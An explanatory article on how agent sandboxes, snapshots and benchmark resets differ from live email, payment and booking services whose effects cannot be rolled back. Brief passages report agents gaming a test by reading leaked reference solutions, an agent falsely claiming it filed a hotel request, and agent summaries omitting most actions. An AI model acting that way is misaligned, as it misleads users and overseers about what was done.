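# Agent test environments that can be reset, and real services that cannot

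## What a reset restores and what it leaves outside

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that runs each action the model chooses and returns the result so the model can choose the next one. Agents can edit files, run commands, query databases, send messages and make payments. Developers build and test them in sandboxes, which are closed environments whose whole state belongs to the people running the test. A live service is an email provider, bank, booking site or working database whose state belongs to someone else or to real users.

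Testers who control the whole state of an environment can save a copy of it, called a snapshot, and restore that copy after a mistake. Restoring is also called "rollback" or "rewind". A reset restores the starting state before each new task or attempt. Agents gain a lot from being able to go back. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 30.6% to 3.4% when exploration was disabled. On a selected subset of the tasks, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a success rate 20 percentage points higher when it searched onward from half-finished states than when it made two fresh attempts.

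Banks don't let customers restore their accounts to an earlier snapshot. Safeguards that rely on restoring may therefore fail on live services, and so may habits that an agent forms in a test environment where a reset erases every mistake. How serious this is depends first on what a restore changes.

### One file, one row, one email

For example, the operator of an agent that corrects customer records saves a snapshot of its sandbox at 10:00. The agent then changes an address in a local file, makes the same change in the company's database on a hosted service, and emails the customer to confirm. At 10:10 the operator notices that the agent picked the wrong customer and restores the snapshot.

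After the reset, the file reads as it did at 10:00. The database row still holds the wrong address, because the snapshot copied the sandbox's disk and the row is on another company's machine. The email is still in the customer's inbox. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same problem. A data-cleaning agent updates remote records and writes a local report of its changes, and restoring only the sandbox leaves a report that no longer matches the database.

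The recovery boundary separates what a restore puts back from what it leaves as it is. A change that an agent makes outside this boundary is an external effect. The boundary's location depends on how the environment is set up. If the database had run inside the sandbox, the restore would have reverted the row along with the file. If the "customer" had been a test mailbox on a fake mail server in the same sandbox, the restore would have removed the email too, and the agent would have worked in an environment where sent emails are easy to undo.

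The operator also has to decide whether to reset the agent's own history. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's progress, including its conversation, plan and pending steps. If the operator restores a 10:00 checkpoint along with the files, the history won't include the email, and the agent may send it again. If the operator keeps the 10:10 history, it will include a file edit that the reset has undone. Guo and colleagues keep the history and add a note on which state was restored and how earlier attempts from that state ended, so that the model might choose differently.

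### Three ways back

Xu and colleagues distinguish three methods of returning to an earlier state. The simplest is replay, in which the harness logs every command and reruns the log from the beginning up to the desired point. Replay needs almost no storage, but its running time grows with the length of the log. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed a version of it on software-repair tasks at 14.2 seconds per return. About half of that time went to rerunning old actions and most of the rest to restarting the agent. Replay also depends on the same commands giving the same results, which fails when one of them reads the clock or queries a service that has since changed. It repeats external effects too, so replaying a payment makes a second payment unless the request carries an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it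 out again.

With a snapshot, the harness saves the state and loads it on demand instead of rerunning earlier steps, so the time to return no longer depends on how many steps came before. Snapshots need storage and a pause at every save. In the 2025 measurements by Xu and colleagues, saving and restoring a program with 2 GB of changed memory took 1.4 seconds with CRIU, a Linux tool that copies running programs but not their files. Docker, which packs software into isolated containers, took 6.9 seconds for 2 GB of changed files and lost whatever was in memory. Saving and restoring a full virtual machine at Amazon took 353 seconds, even with no changes.

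Saving and restoring a machine has since become much faster. Dong and colleagues measured about 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 seconds to restore a whole machine with E2B, a sandbox system for agents. Their own system needs 10.8 milliseconds of work to save and 1.9 to restore, because it copies only what changed since the last snapshot. On their tasks, one step changed about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the file system. They restore files and memory together because, if only the files were restored, a running program would still hold contents that are no longer on the disk.

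However fast a reset is, it restores only what is inside the sandbox. Xu and colleagues point out that even a perfect copy can fail to restore an open network connection, because the state of the machine at the other end has changed and it no longer accepts the old sequence numbers or login tokens. Columbia University's DAPLab, which publishes open-source snapshot tools for agents, acknowledges that local checkpoints are not enough for external web services.

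The third method can undo changes outside the test environment. Someone defines an inverse for each action, and the harness runs the inverses in reverse order. Planarian does this for databases. A program between the agent and the database saves the old values of the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it touched, all in one transaction (a group of operations that take effect together or not at all). To undo the change, it restores the old values and deletes any rows the agent added. It refuses any request that it cannot make undoable in this way. The overhead was 1% to 3% of completion time on system and database administration tasks.

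By design, the prototype handles only database statements, and its guarantee holds only if nobody else touches the same data in the meantime. Xu and colleagues reject inverse actions as a general method because too many operations, including file deletion and network traffic, have no inverse. Their objection seems about right for email but too strong for a database that keeps old values. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, even offer their own branches.

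### Where agent systems draw the line

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve agent systems that save and restore state, and found three recurring recovery boundaries.

The narrowest kind of reset restores framework state, meaning the agent's conversation, workflow progress and pending steps. LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of steps, saves a checkpoint after each round of steps. When a developer resumes from an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph reruns everything after it, including tool calls. CrewAI, a similar library, saves a checkpoint by default when a task finishes. Neither library's checkpoints include the files that the agent edited.

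Coding agents more often save the workspace, meaning the project's files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves a checkpoint before it writes a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. It keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and skips files above 10 MB. Cline, a coding assistant, keeps a hidden version history of the project and lets the user restore the files, the task history, or both. This choice is convenient, but restoring only one can leave the files and the task history out of sync.

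The broadest resets cover the whole machine. E2B, for example, copies the disk, memory and running programs, and a restore creates a new sandbox from that copy.

Applied to the agent with the wrong customer, the three boundaries give this:

| What the operator restores | Conversation | Local file | Row, database inside the sandbox | Row, hosted database | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | goes back | stays changed | stays changed | stays changed | stays sent |
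| Workspace files | depends on the tool | goes back | usually stays changed | stays changed | stays sent |
| Whole machine | goes back if the agent runs inside it | goes back | goes back | stays changed | stays sent |

Widening the boundary fixes the middle of the table and does nothing for the last two columns.

### The restored state, written out

Wu and colleagues put this into a formula. They split an agent system into components $P_1, \dots, P_n$, which they call processes: the conversation might be one, the workspace files another, a running tool a third. The set of all of them is $\mathcal{P}$. Each component changes at its own pace, and $s_i^{k_i}$ stands for the state of component $P_i$ after its $k_i$-th change. A checkpoint covers some subset $K$ of $\mathcal{P}$ and records one state for each member:

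$$C_K = (s_i^{k_i})_{P_i \in K}$$

The set $K$ is the recovery boundary. Everything beyond the agent system (mailboxes, payment systems, remote databases, people) belongs to the outside world, $W$. Suppose now that the operator restores $C_K$ at time $t_r$. The agent resumes from

$$\hat{X} = \big( C_K \oplus R,\; W^{t_r} \big)$$

Here $\hat{X}$ is the whole restored configuration. $C_K$ supplies the saved states, and $R$ collects the states of the components outside the boundary after the restore. Each of those components may keep its current state, restart from an earlier one, or take one rebuilt from another source. The sign $\oplus$ joins the two groups into a single internal state, and $W^{t_r}$ is the outside world at the moment of the restore.

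In the example, if $K$ contains only the workspace files, the agent resumes with files from 10:00 and a conversation from 10:10, and the customer already has the email. No uninterrupted run would have produced that combination. If the checkpoint covers every component, so that $K = \mathcal{P}$, then $R$ is empty, but the reset still doesn't change $W^{t_r}$, and the customer still has the email.

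### Why a message has to wait

Long before language models, engineers met this difficulty in distributed systems, where several computers cooperate by passing messages, when one computer crashed and restarted from an old checkpoint. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call a state inconsistent if one computer has received a message that, according to the sender's state, the sender never sent. Engineers can fix this inside the system by rolling the receiver back too, but they cannot roll back the outside world. A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it paid out.

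The output commit problem is that before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must ensure that it can always recover the state that produced the message, whatever fails later. Otherwise it might restart from a point before the message and continue as if it had never sent it.

The usual solution is to delay output. Strom and Yemini worked out one version in 1985, and their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, uses a printer as an example. Computer B has a line to print that depends on a message from computer A. That message depends on an earlier input to A, which A has not yet written to safe storage. Every message carries a list of the inputs it depends on, so B can compare the list with what each machine has stored and hold the line back until all the inputs are stored. Meanwhile, the computers keep exchanging messages without waiting, but output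 reaches the user more slowly.

Restoring saved state protects against crashes in which the machine stops but the saved state is sound. It helps much less when the saved state is itself wrong. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) showed in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* that a program must save its work before showing output to survive a crash, but that to survive a bug it must not save once it is on a path that leads to the failure, or each restart will repeat the failure. In their tests on real programs, these two rules conflicted for more than 90% of application faults. They also assumed that a faulty program crashes before it shows anything wrong.

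An agent can email the wrong customer without crashing or breaking the output commit rule, as long as the harness stores the mistaken conclusion before the email goes out. Preventing this error requires a check on the decision before the email is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extends the delay to make such a check. It holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. In the paper's test set of 45 risky workflows, it stopped every violation before release, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. However, the check is only as good as its rules, and a polite, permitted email to the wrong person could satisfy many of them. An agent that needs the customer's reply to finish its task also cannot hold the email until the task is finished. Once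 Cordon releases a message, it can only keep a record of it and help offset the damage.

### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

In database research, Gray (1981) drew a related distinction between "protected" actions, which a system can and must undo if a transaction fails, and "real" actions, which nobody can undo. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) addressed the cases in between with compensating transactions, which range from a plain undo to special-purpose repairs.

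Work on agents has settled on three classes. An action is reversible if someone can put the earlier state back exactly, before anyone outside has acted on the change. In the notation of *Revisable by Design* (2026), an action $a$ is reversible if there is an inverse $a^{-1}$ such that

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}$$

which means that carrying out $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ amounts to doing nothing. An action is compensable if no one can erase it but a second action can offset it at some cost, as a refund offsets a payment. It is irreversible if neither will do, or if the offset costs too much to be worth making. Protection against an irreversible action has to come beforehand. It can take the form of a preview (or dry run), which shows what an action would do without doing it, or of an approval gate, a rule that stops the agent until a person agrees. *Can You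 Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared format in which different tools can declare how far their actions can be undone.

The line between compensable and irreversible effects is not sharp. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible, although a refund would correct many ordinary payments. A follow-up corrects an email that gave the wrong meeting time but does little for one that disclosed someone's medical record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, explains that external effects often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

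An action can also become harder to reverse after the agent has taken it. *Revisable by Design* treats how much of a task can be rolled back as a structural property, fixed by the agent's tools and known before the task starts. A list of tools gives a first estimate, but it doesn't account for what other people do after the agent acts. At 10:02, the wrong address in the hosted database can be reversed by writing the old one back. At 10:30, the warehouse prints a label from that row and a parcel leaves. A single command can still restore the old address, but the parcel is on its way to a stranger. Recovering it will take a phone call and a second shipment, and may not work.

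## What email, payment and booking services let a user take back

Restoring a snapshot could not bring back the email sent to the wrong customer. The operator might still have checked whether the email provider could recall it, because many live services have their own undo features. Unlike a snapshot, these features reverse one action at a time, and the provider decides who can use them and for how long.

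### Email

*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) defines the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which mail servers use to pass messages to each other. The sending server gives the addresses of the sender and recipients, transmits the text and marks its end. It can abort with a reset command before it starts sending the text. If the receiving server answers the finished text with a success code, it takes responsibility for the message and must deliver it, retry for a reasonable time, or notify the sender that delivery failed. SMTP has no command for withdrawing a message once the receiving server has accepted it.

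The "undo send" button works before this handover. Gmail holds a message for five seconds by default and 30 at most, according to Levine (2023) in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Clicking the button moves the message from the sending queue back to the drafts, according to ITPro Today's *Google's Undo Send feature is better than Outlook Recall Message*. Outlook for Mac can wait up to 120 seconds, and Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac* acknowledges that this is not "true message recall". Strom and Yemini delayed their printer's output in the same way, but with undo send a person does the checking.

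The delay that lets a user undo sending an email is a feature of the mail app. Gmail's API, which many agents use, has methods for sending, trashing and restoring messages, but none for unsending them. A developer who wants a delay has to build one, for example by letting the agent write only drafts, which are sent later. A draft also lets the user preview the exact text and recipients.

Message recall can delete an email from the recipient's mailbox, but only where the sender's organisation has permission to do so. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, a recall deletes the message from colleagues' mailboxes, by default even if they have read it. The system keeps trying for up to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online* reports that users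 can by default recall messages up to a year old, and that administrators can set the limit anywhere from five minutes to ten years. Recall does not delete copies that a recipient forwarded manually.

Microsoft has reported that 98% of the millions of email recalls each day succeed. This rate covers only recalls that people tried, and hardly any of the failures involved recipients outside the organisation, so it is a poor guide to whether a user can recall an email to a customer.

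Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) reported that Microsoft could recall messages from any Exchange Online organisation, but limited recall to the sender's own organisation for legal and privacy reasons. Microsoft scheduled a version that works across organisations for mid-August 2026. Its *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) explains that a recall fails unless the receiving organisation has switched the feature on and added the sender's organisation to a list of trusted ones. If the wrong customer in the example uses Gmail, the operator can't recall the email.

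Deleting mail is easier to reverse, at least for a person using the ordinary app. Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, and administrators of business accounts can recover them for another 25. Exchange Online keeps messages for 14 days by default after a user empties the deleted items folder, and administrators can extend this to 30. But an agent can bypass the trash. Google warns in *Method: users.messages.delete* that this call deletes a message immediately and permanently, and advises developers to use the trash method instead. The call requires full access to the mailbox, so a developer can prevent permanent deletion by granting the agent a narrower permission that still lets it tidy the inbox.

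### Cards and bank transfers

How a card payment can be reversed depends on which stage it has reached. Suppose an agent orders a €200 chair for its user. First, in a step called authorisation, the shop asks the bank that issued the card whether the money is available, and the bank reserves it. The shop collects the money later, often when it ships the chair, with a second request called capture. Before capture, the shop can void the payment, which cancels the reservation at little or no cost, although the €200 may take some days to become available again. After capture, the shop has to issue a refund, a new payment in the opposite direction that typically takes several business days. Many payment processors keep the fee for the original sale when it is refunded.

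The user can only ask for a void or a refund, but can start a chargeback by asking the bank that issued the card to take the money back from the shop. Card networks commonly allow about 120 days for this, depending on the type of dispute. Separately, US law gives credit card holders 60 days from the statement to report a billing error in writing. The shop can contest the chargeback and usually pays a fee.

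Chargebacks exist for fraud, wrong amounts, and goods that never arrived or did not match their description. If a user gives an agent a card and the agent orders the wrong chair, none of these grounds clearly applies. The user could argue that the payment was unauthorised because the agent exceeded its instructions, but the shop received a valid order and would have good reason to object.

An instant bank transfer is final once the money reaches the recipient's account, which takes seconds with FedNow in the United States or SEPA Instant in the euro area. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient generally has to agree. UK banks must reimburse many customers who were tricked by a scammer into making a transfer, but they don't have to reimburse a customer who paid the wrong person by mistake.

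Some of the protection now comes before payment. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number and report any mismatch before the customer approves a transfer. This check catches a mistyped account number, but not a wrong amount or the wrong supplier picked from a list of real ones.

If the shop had collected the same €200 by ordinary SEPA direct debit, the user could have demanded it back within eight weeks without giving a reason. An agent that chooses a payment method therefore also chooses how easily its user can get the money back, and a typical checkout page doesn't mention this. For an agent working for the shop, the refund is the risky action, because a shop that refunds the wrong customer has to persuade that customer to pay again. Idempotency keys don't help with any of this, because they only prevent duplicates and the mistake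 is in the first payment.

### Flights

If a customer books a flight a week or more before departure, US law requires the airline to let them hold the reservation at the quoted fare without payment, or cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours (eCFR, *Customer Service Plan*, current text). The airline needs to offer only one of these options, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013). An agent that pays immediately may therefore not be able to cancel for free, because the airline may offer only the unpaid hold.

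Southwest Airlines' *Customer Service Plan* promises a full refund to the original form of payment, but only if the customer has not changed the reservation since booking. Cathay Pacific's *US DOT 24hrs Rule*, a notice to travel agencies, applies the rule to bookings made in the United States, including those paid for with miles. The legal duty falls on airlines, so a traveller who books through an online travel agency may depend on the agency's own terms.

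After 24 hours, or for a flight that leaves within the week, any refund or credit depends on the fare conditions. A non-refundable ticket may still be worth a credit towards another flight, sometimes minus a fee, while the cheapest fares can lose their whole value. The US refund rules in the Federal Register's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) cover flights that the airline cancels or changes significantly, so they don't help a traveller whose agent picked the wrong date.

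A full refund doesn't guarantee that a user can get the same booking back. Suppose an agent has to move a trip from Tuesday to Wednesday. It cancels the Tuesday ticket within the 24-hour refund window, gets all the money back, and then finds that Wednesday is full. By then, someone else has bought the Tuesday seat or the fare has gone up by $150, so the agent can't undo the cancellation. Booking Wednesday before cancelling Tuesday would have avoided this, though the user would have paid for both tickets for a few minutes.

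### What is left after an undo

The table puts these rules side by side. "Undo" here includes compensation such as a refund.

| Action | Preview offered | Undo window | Who can undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email in the Gmail app | Draft | 5 to 30 seconds | Sender | Nothing within the window; afterwards, the delivered message |
| Send an email within one Exchange Online organisation | Draft | One year by default | Sender, if the administrator allows it | Forwarded copies and what people have read |
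| Move a Gmail message to the trash | The message itself | 30 days | Mailbox owner | Nothing |
| Delete a Gmail message permanently through the programming interface | The message itself | None | Nobody | Copies in other people's mailboxes |
| Pay by card, before capture | Order total | Until capture | Shop | A reservation on the card, sometimes for days |
| Pay by card, after capture | Order total | Shop's refund terms; often about 120 days for a chargeback | Shop, or the card's issuer at the user's request | Fees, delay and possibly a dispute |
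| Send an instant bank transfer | Name check in some countries | None | Recipient, by agreeing to return the money | The money in another person's account |
| Book a US flight a week or more ahead | Fare and itinerary, sometimes an unpaid hold | 24 hours | Customer | Possibly a higher fare on rebooking |
| Cancel a flight | Refund terms | Usually none | Airline, if it is willing and has a seat | The loss of the old seat or price |

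Live services offer some form of undo for most rows of the table, and some kind of preview for nearly every row. But the services designed their undo windows for people who have just pressed "send" and are still looking at the screen, and an agent's user may not be watching when the agent acts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds from when the agent started work until it stopped. About one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If an email agent worked at the same pace and sent a message at the start of a median turn, Gmail's longest window for undoing a send would close before the user saw the result. If an agent booked a flight at the start of a 45-minute turn, the user would still have more than 23 hours to cancel it when the turn ended.

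The user may not notice the mistake at the end of the turn either. In a study of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agents' closing summaries mentioned about one action in eleven (reported in Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven*, 2026). An agent that sends emails or makes payments should probably list each one separately, with the time left to undo it.

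### Test modes

Many payment, booking and email companies also run a test mode, which accepts the same kinds of requests as the live service but has no effect outside the test. The payment company Stripe provides test card numbers that each trigger a set outcome, such as a successful payment, a declined card or a chargeback, so a developer can rehearse in minutes a dispute that would take weeks with a real bank. Duffel, which sells flights through a programming interface, has a fictional airline for test bookings. Amazon's email service has simulated addresses that imitate a delivery, a bounce or a spam complaint.

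A test mode is similar to a sandbox. The main difference is that its state is stored on the service's machines. A developer can often clear the test data there but usually can't save it and restore it at will.

Email, payment and booking companies keep their test modes safe by leaving other people out. Nobody reads a test email, so nobody replies to it, forwards it or acts on it. The result of a test payment depends on the card number the developer typed, whereas a real bank may refuse a payment because it looks unusual for that customer. Nobody else is trying to buy the last seat on a fictional airline's flight, so an agent could cancel and rebook it all day without losing the seat. This makes mistakenly moving a booking from Tuesday to Wednesday look harmless.

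A successful test shows that the developer's program can make a valid request and handle the response. It doesn't show what a particular live action would do, because the test mode doesn't contain the real customer or order. SendGrid, an email delivery company, comes a little closer with a setting that checks an actual message for formatting errors without delivering it, but an email to the wrong customer would still pass.

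### How often agents do something irreversible

The best available figure for how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic, which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions that an agent requests, such as running a command or sending a message) from its public programming interface. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. It also estimated that 73% of calls had a person involved in some way, but it treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

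Claude also rated how irreversible each call was, based on its context. Anthropic checked the method against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the sampled calls. Claude could not see everything that determines whether an action is reversible. A call that changes one row in a database looks harmless if Claude can't see that a warehouse prints labels from that row. But some of the 8,000 calls may have had no real effect, because Anthropic could not separate live use from evaluations and simulations. For instance, it couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

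The mix of work also lowers the overall figure. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent can edit files hundreds of times in a single task. If every irreversible call had come from the other half, the rate there would be about 1.6%. Anthropic did not publish a rate for work outside software, but it is probably between the overall figure and 1.6%.

A rate per call can also sound more reassuring than it should, because agents make many calls. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a run of 100 would be

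$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55$$

or about 55%. A hundred calls is on the long side but not extreme. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 355,942 tool calls in their sessions, about 61 per session, which would give 39%. At the data company Funnel, a test of two models on its internal data agent found averages of 19 and 11 calls, according to armincat (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*. Those would give about 14% and 8%.

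The calls in a run are not independent, however, because what an agent does next depends on its task, its tools and what it has just done. In one of Funnel's runs, the agent repeated the same successful database query 254 times because it did not account for the tool never showing more than 20 rows. Rereading data is harmless, but an agent stuck in the same way with an email tool would take many irreversible actions in a single run.

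If 1,000 runs of 100 calls each include 800 irreversible calls, the share of runs with an irreversible action could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%. It is 80% if each of those calls falls in a different run, and 0.8% if they fill eight runs completely. Anthropic's figure is compatible with any share in that range. The 55% estimate assumes that every call is equally likely to be irreversible. The true share is probably lower, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails while one that fixes code may send none.

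Clustering does not change the average number of irreversible calls, which is 0.8 per 100 in every case. *Revisable by Design* similarly finds that if $\rho$ is the share of a task's actions that either change nothing or can be undone exactly, a run of $n$ actions contains on average at least $(1-\rho)\,n$ that are hard to take back. It counts compensable actions among these, so its definition would give a higher total than Anthropic's 0.8%. For an operator with thousands of runs a day, the average matters more than the 55%, because it determines how many emails and payments somebody may have to deal with afterwards.

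Anthropic could not measure how irreversible calls cluster because it could not reliably link its customers' separate calls into whole runs. Its data also came from a single company's models and covered only late 2025 and early 2026.

No later study seems to have repeated the count. The closest is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools. It found that the share of usage going to tools for acting, rather than reading or analysing, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated usage from downloads and did not rate whether actions can be undone. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. A mouse click in one of these tools can sort a list or buy a ticket, so the tool's name doesn't show whether the action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026)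 lists 536 tools and rates how far their actions can be undone, but it does not count how often agents use them.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. These users probably ask for more emails, purchases and bookings than programmers do. If so, the 0.8% figure is now too low.

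## Benchmarks that restore their starting state after every task

Anthropic's figures came mostly from agents that people were already using. Most other figures about agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In a benchmark with resets, the harness loads a starting state for each task, lets the agent act, compares the end state with a target, and then discards everything.

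### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests customer service agents at an invented shop and an invented airline. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop won't allow both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. A second language model plays Mei, following instructions that the agent can't see.

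The agent reads the shop's policy, looks up the order, answers Mei's questions and changes the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. Here the only correct change is to return the bottle and refund it to a particular credit card. The program also checks that the agent's messages contain two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64, because Mei wanted to know what each option would save. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The next try starts from the original database.

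This kind of scoring accepts any route to the right result and doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that tells a hotel guest it has requested a quiet room, even though the booking's field for special requests is still empty. Microsoft's benchmark has 507 tasks in five areas of business. It starts new server processes for every attempt and destroys them afterwards, even if the run fails.

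Other benchmarks follow the same four steps but restore different things. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) copies 11 popular websites, including Gmail, Airbnb and Uber, and provides 112 tasks for them. Each copy keeps its state in the browser's storage, so an email sent from the Gmail copy never leaves the browser. A configuration page sets up the task, and the agent opens a second page when it has finished. A program then checks whether the changes in storage match the values the task requires, and a language model grades any written answer. Opening a third page clears the storage. When REAL came out in April 2025, the best model solved 41% of the tasks.

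*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies the programming interfaces of four business services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. The agent writes code that appears to call the real services, but the sandbox intercepts the traffic and sends it to the copies. The benchmark has 224 tasks, and each run of a task gets its own freshly filled database. The harness saves every table before and after the run and lists every row the agent added, deleted or changed.

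AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as the payment app Venmo, for about 100 invented people. It has 101 database tables and 750 tasks, according to *ProST* (2025), and hand-written tests check the final database. *OSWorld* (2024) resets a whole computer by returning a virtual machine to a snapshot. It then copies in the files for the task and can run commands to finish the setup, such as turning an open presentation to page five.

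### Why testers reset

Resets make comparisons fair because every model starts from the same state. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of its 507 tasks, a total of 121,680 attempts. On a shared live booking service, models tested later would find fewer free rooms because earlier ones had already booked some.

Resettable copies also let other people repeat a test. Live websites change their prices, stock and layout, so a score from March may mean little in June. Garg and colleagues hold all of these constant, along with the date. They can also switch on rare problems, such as a ride service that finds no driver, which a real company would be unlikely to arrange for a tester. Resettable copies protect outsiders too, because nobody receives the agent's messages or loses a room to a test booking.

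*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot run, excluded from its results, in which a faulty setup left the reference solutions to coding tasks in the project's hidden history. Agents that worked through the tasks in one long session learned to look there and reached a 100% success rate by the third task. Agents that started each task afresh never did this, because each reset deleted what they had found out. The resets kept the leaked solutions from inflating these agents' scores, but they also concealed a serious fault in the test environment.

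### Success at least once and success every time

If every try starts from the same state, testers can treat the tries as independent and ask two different questions about them. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each try at a task succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

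An agent that has a 60% chance of success on each try has a pass@4 (at least one success in four tries) of $1 - 0.4^4$, or 97.4%, and a pass^4 (success on all four tries) of $0.6^4$, or 13.0%.

Testers don't know $p$, so they run a task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

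and average them over all tasks. The fraction in the second formula is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. The fraction in the first is the share in which every run failed.

Microsoft published both measures for 20 tries. Three of the models show how far they can diverge:

| Model | Average success per try | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
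| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Opus and Kimi score about the same on average. Kimi solves more tasks if it can keep trying, while Opus solves a smaller set more reliably. Tasks also differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 tries on 128 tasks and never passed 45 others. If it had a 65.4% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 tries on about 0.02% of them.

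pass@k makes sense for writing code, where a developer can run the tests on ten attempts and keep one that works. It is a poor guide to sending emails or making bookings. An agent that retries until it succeeds, with a chance $p$ each time, will on average fail

$$\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.67$$

times first. If it gives up after four tries, the average is 0.65. So for 1,000 customers, the agent that scores 97.4% on pass@4 would eventually serve 974 of them, and would make about 650 failed tries along the way. In a benchmark, the reset removes all 650. On a live service, each one would have stood.

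Some of the 650 might have changed nothing, but any that did would alter the starting point for the next try, whose chance of success might then no longer be 60%. Somebody would also have to notice each failure, since a live service has no target database to compare with. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts over, because real agents "only have one chance to serve the user". Search methods that backtrack during a task also depend on resets.

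For a live service, pass^k is the more useful measure because it shows how often k customers with the same request would all get the right result. But it too counts only successes, so two agents can have the same score even if one fails by stopping to ask for help and the other by refunding the wrong person.

### What the reset deletes

A reset after every task leaves five kinds of consequence unmeasured:

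- The harm done by failed tries. In most benchmarks a failed run scores 0 whether the agent did nothing or deleted a customer's records.
- The reactions of people who received a message. τ-bench's simulated customer answers the agent during the conversation, but disappears when it ends. If the agent changes another customer's order by mistake, that customer never complains.
- Carry-over into the next task. A wrong address saved in one task would send a parcel astray in a later one, but the later task starts with the right address.
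- Effects that appear later. Agent-Diff stops a run after eight minutes at most, while a missed insurance payment may not matter until somebody makes a claim.
- The cost of cleaning up. A tester discards a sandbox with one command. A company has to find out what the agent changed, decide what the records should contain, and perhaps apologise to someone.

### How much an end-state comparison catches

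Comparing end states does catch some harm before the reset removes it. Agent-Diff is the strictest of the benchmarks described so far. Every change in the database must match something the task asked for or belong to a short list of harmless fields, such as the time of the last update. A single unexplained change reduces the task's score to zero, so an agent that makes eight of ten required changes but also deletes an unrelated file gets 0 out of 10, not 8. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent changed anything else. This criticism seems too harsh, since τ-bench requires the final database to be identical to the target, and an extra refund would make it different.

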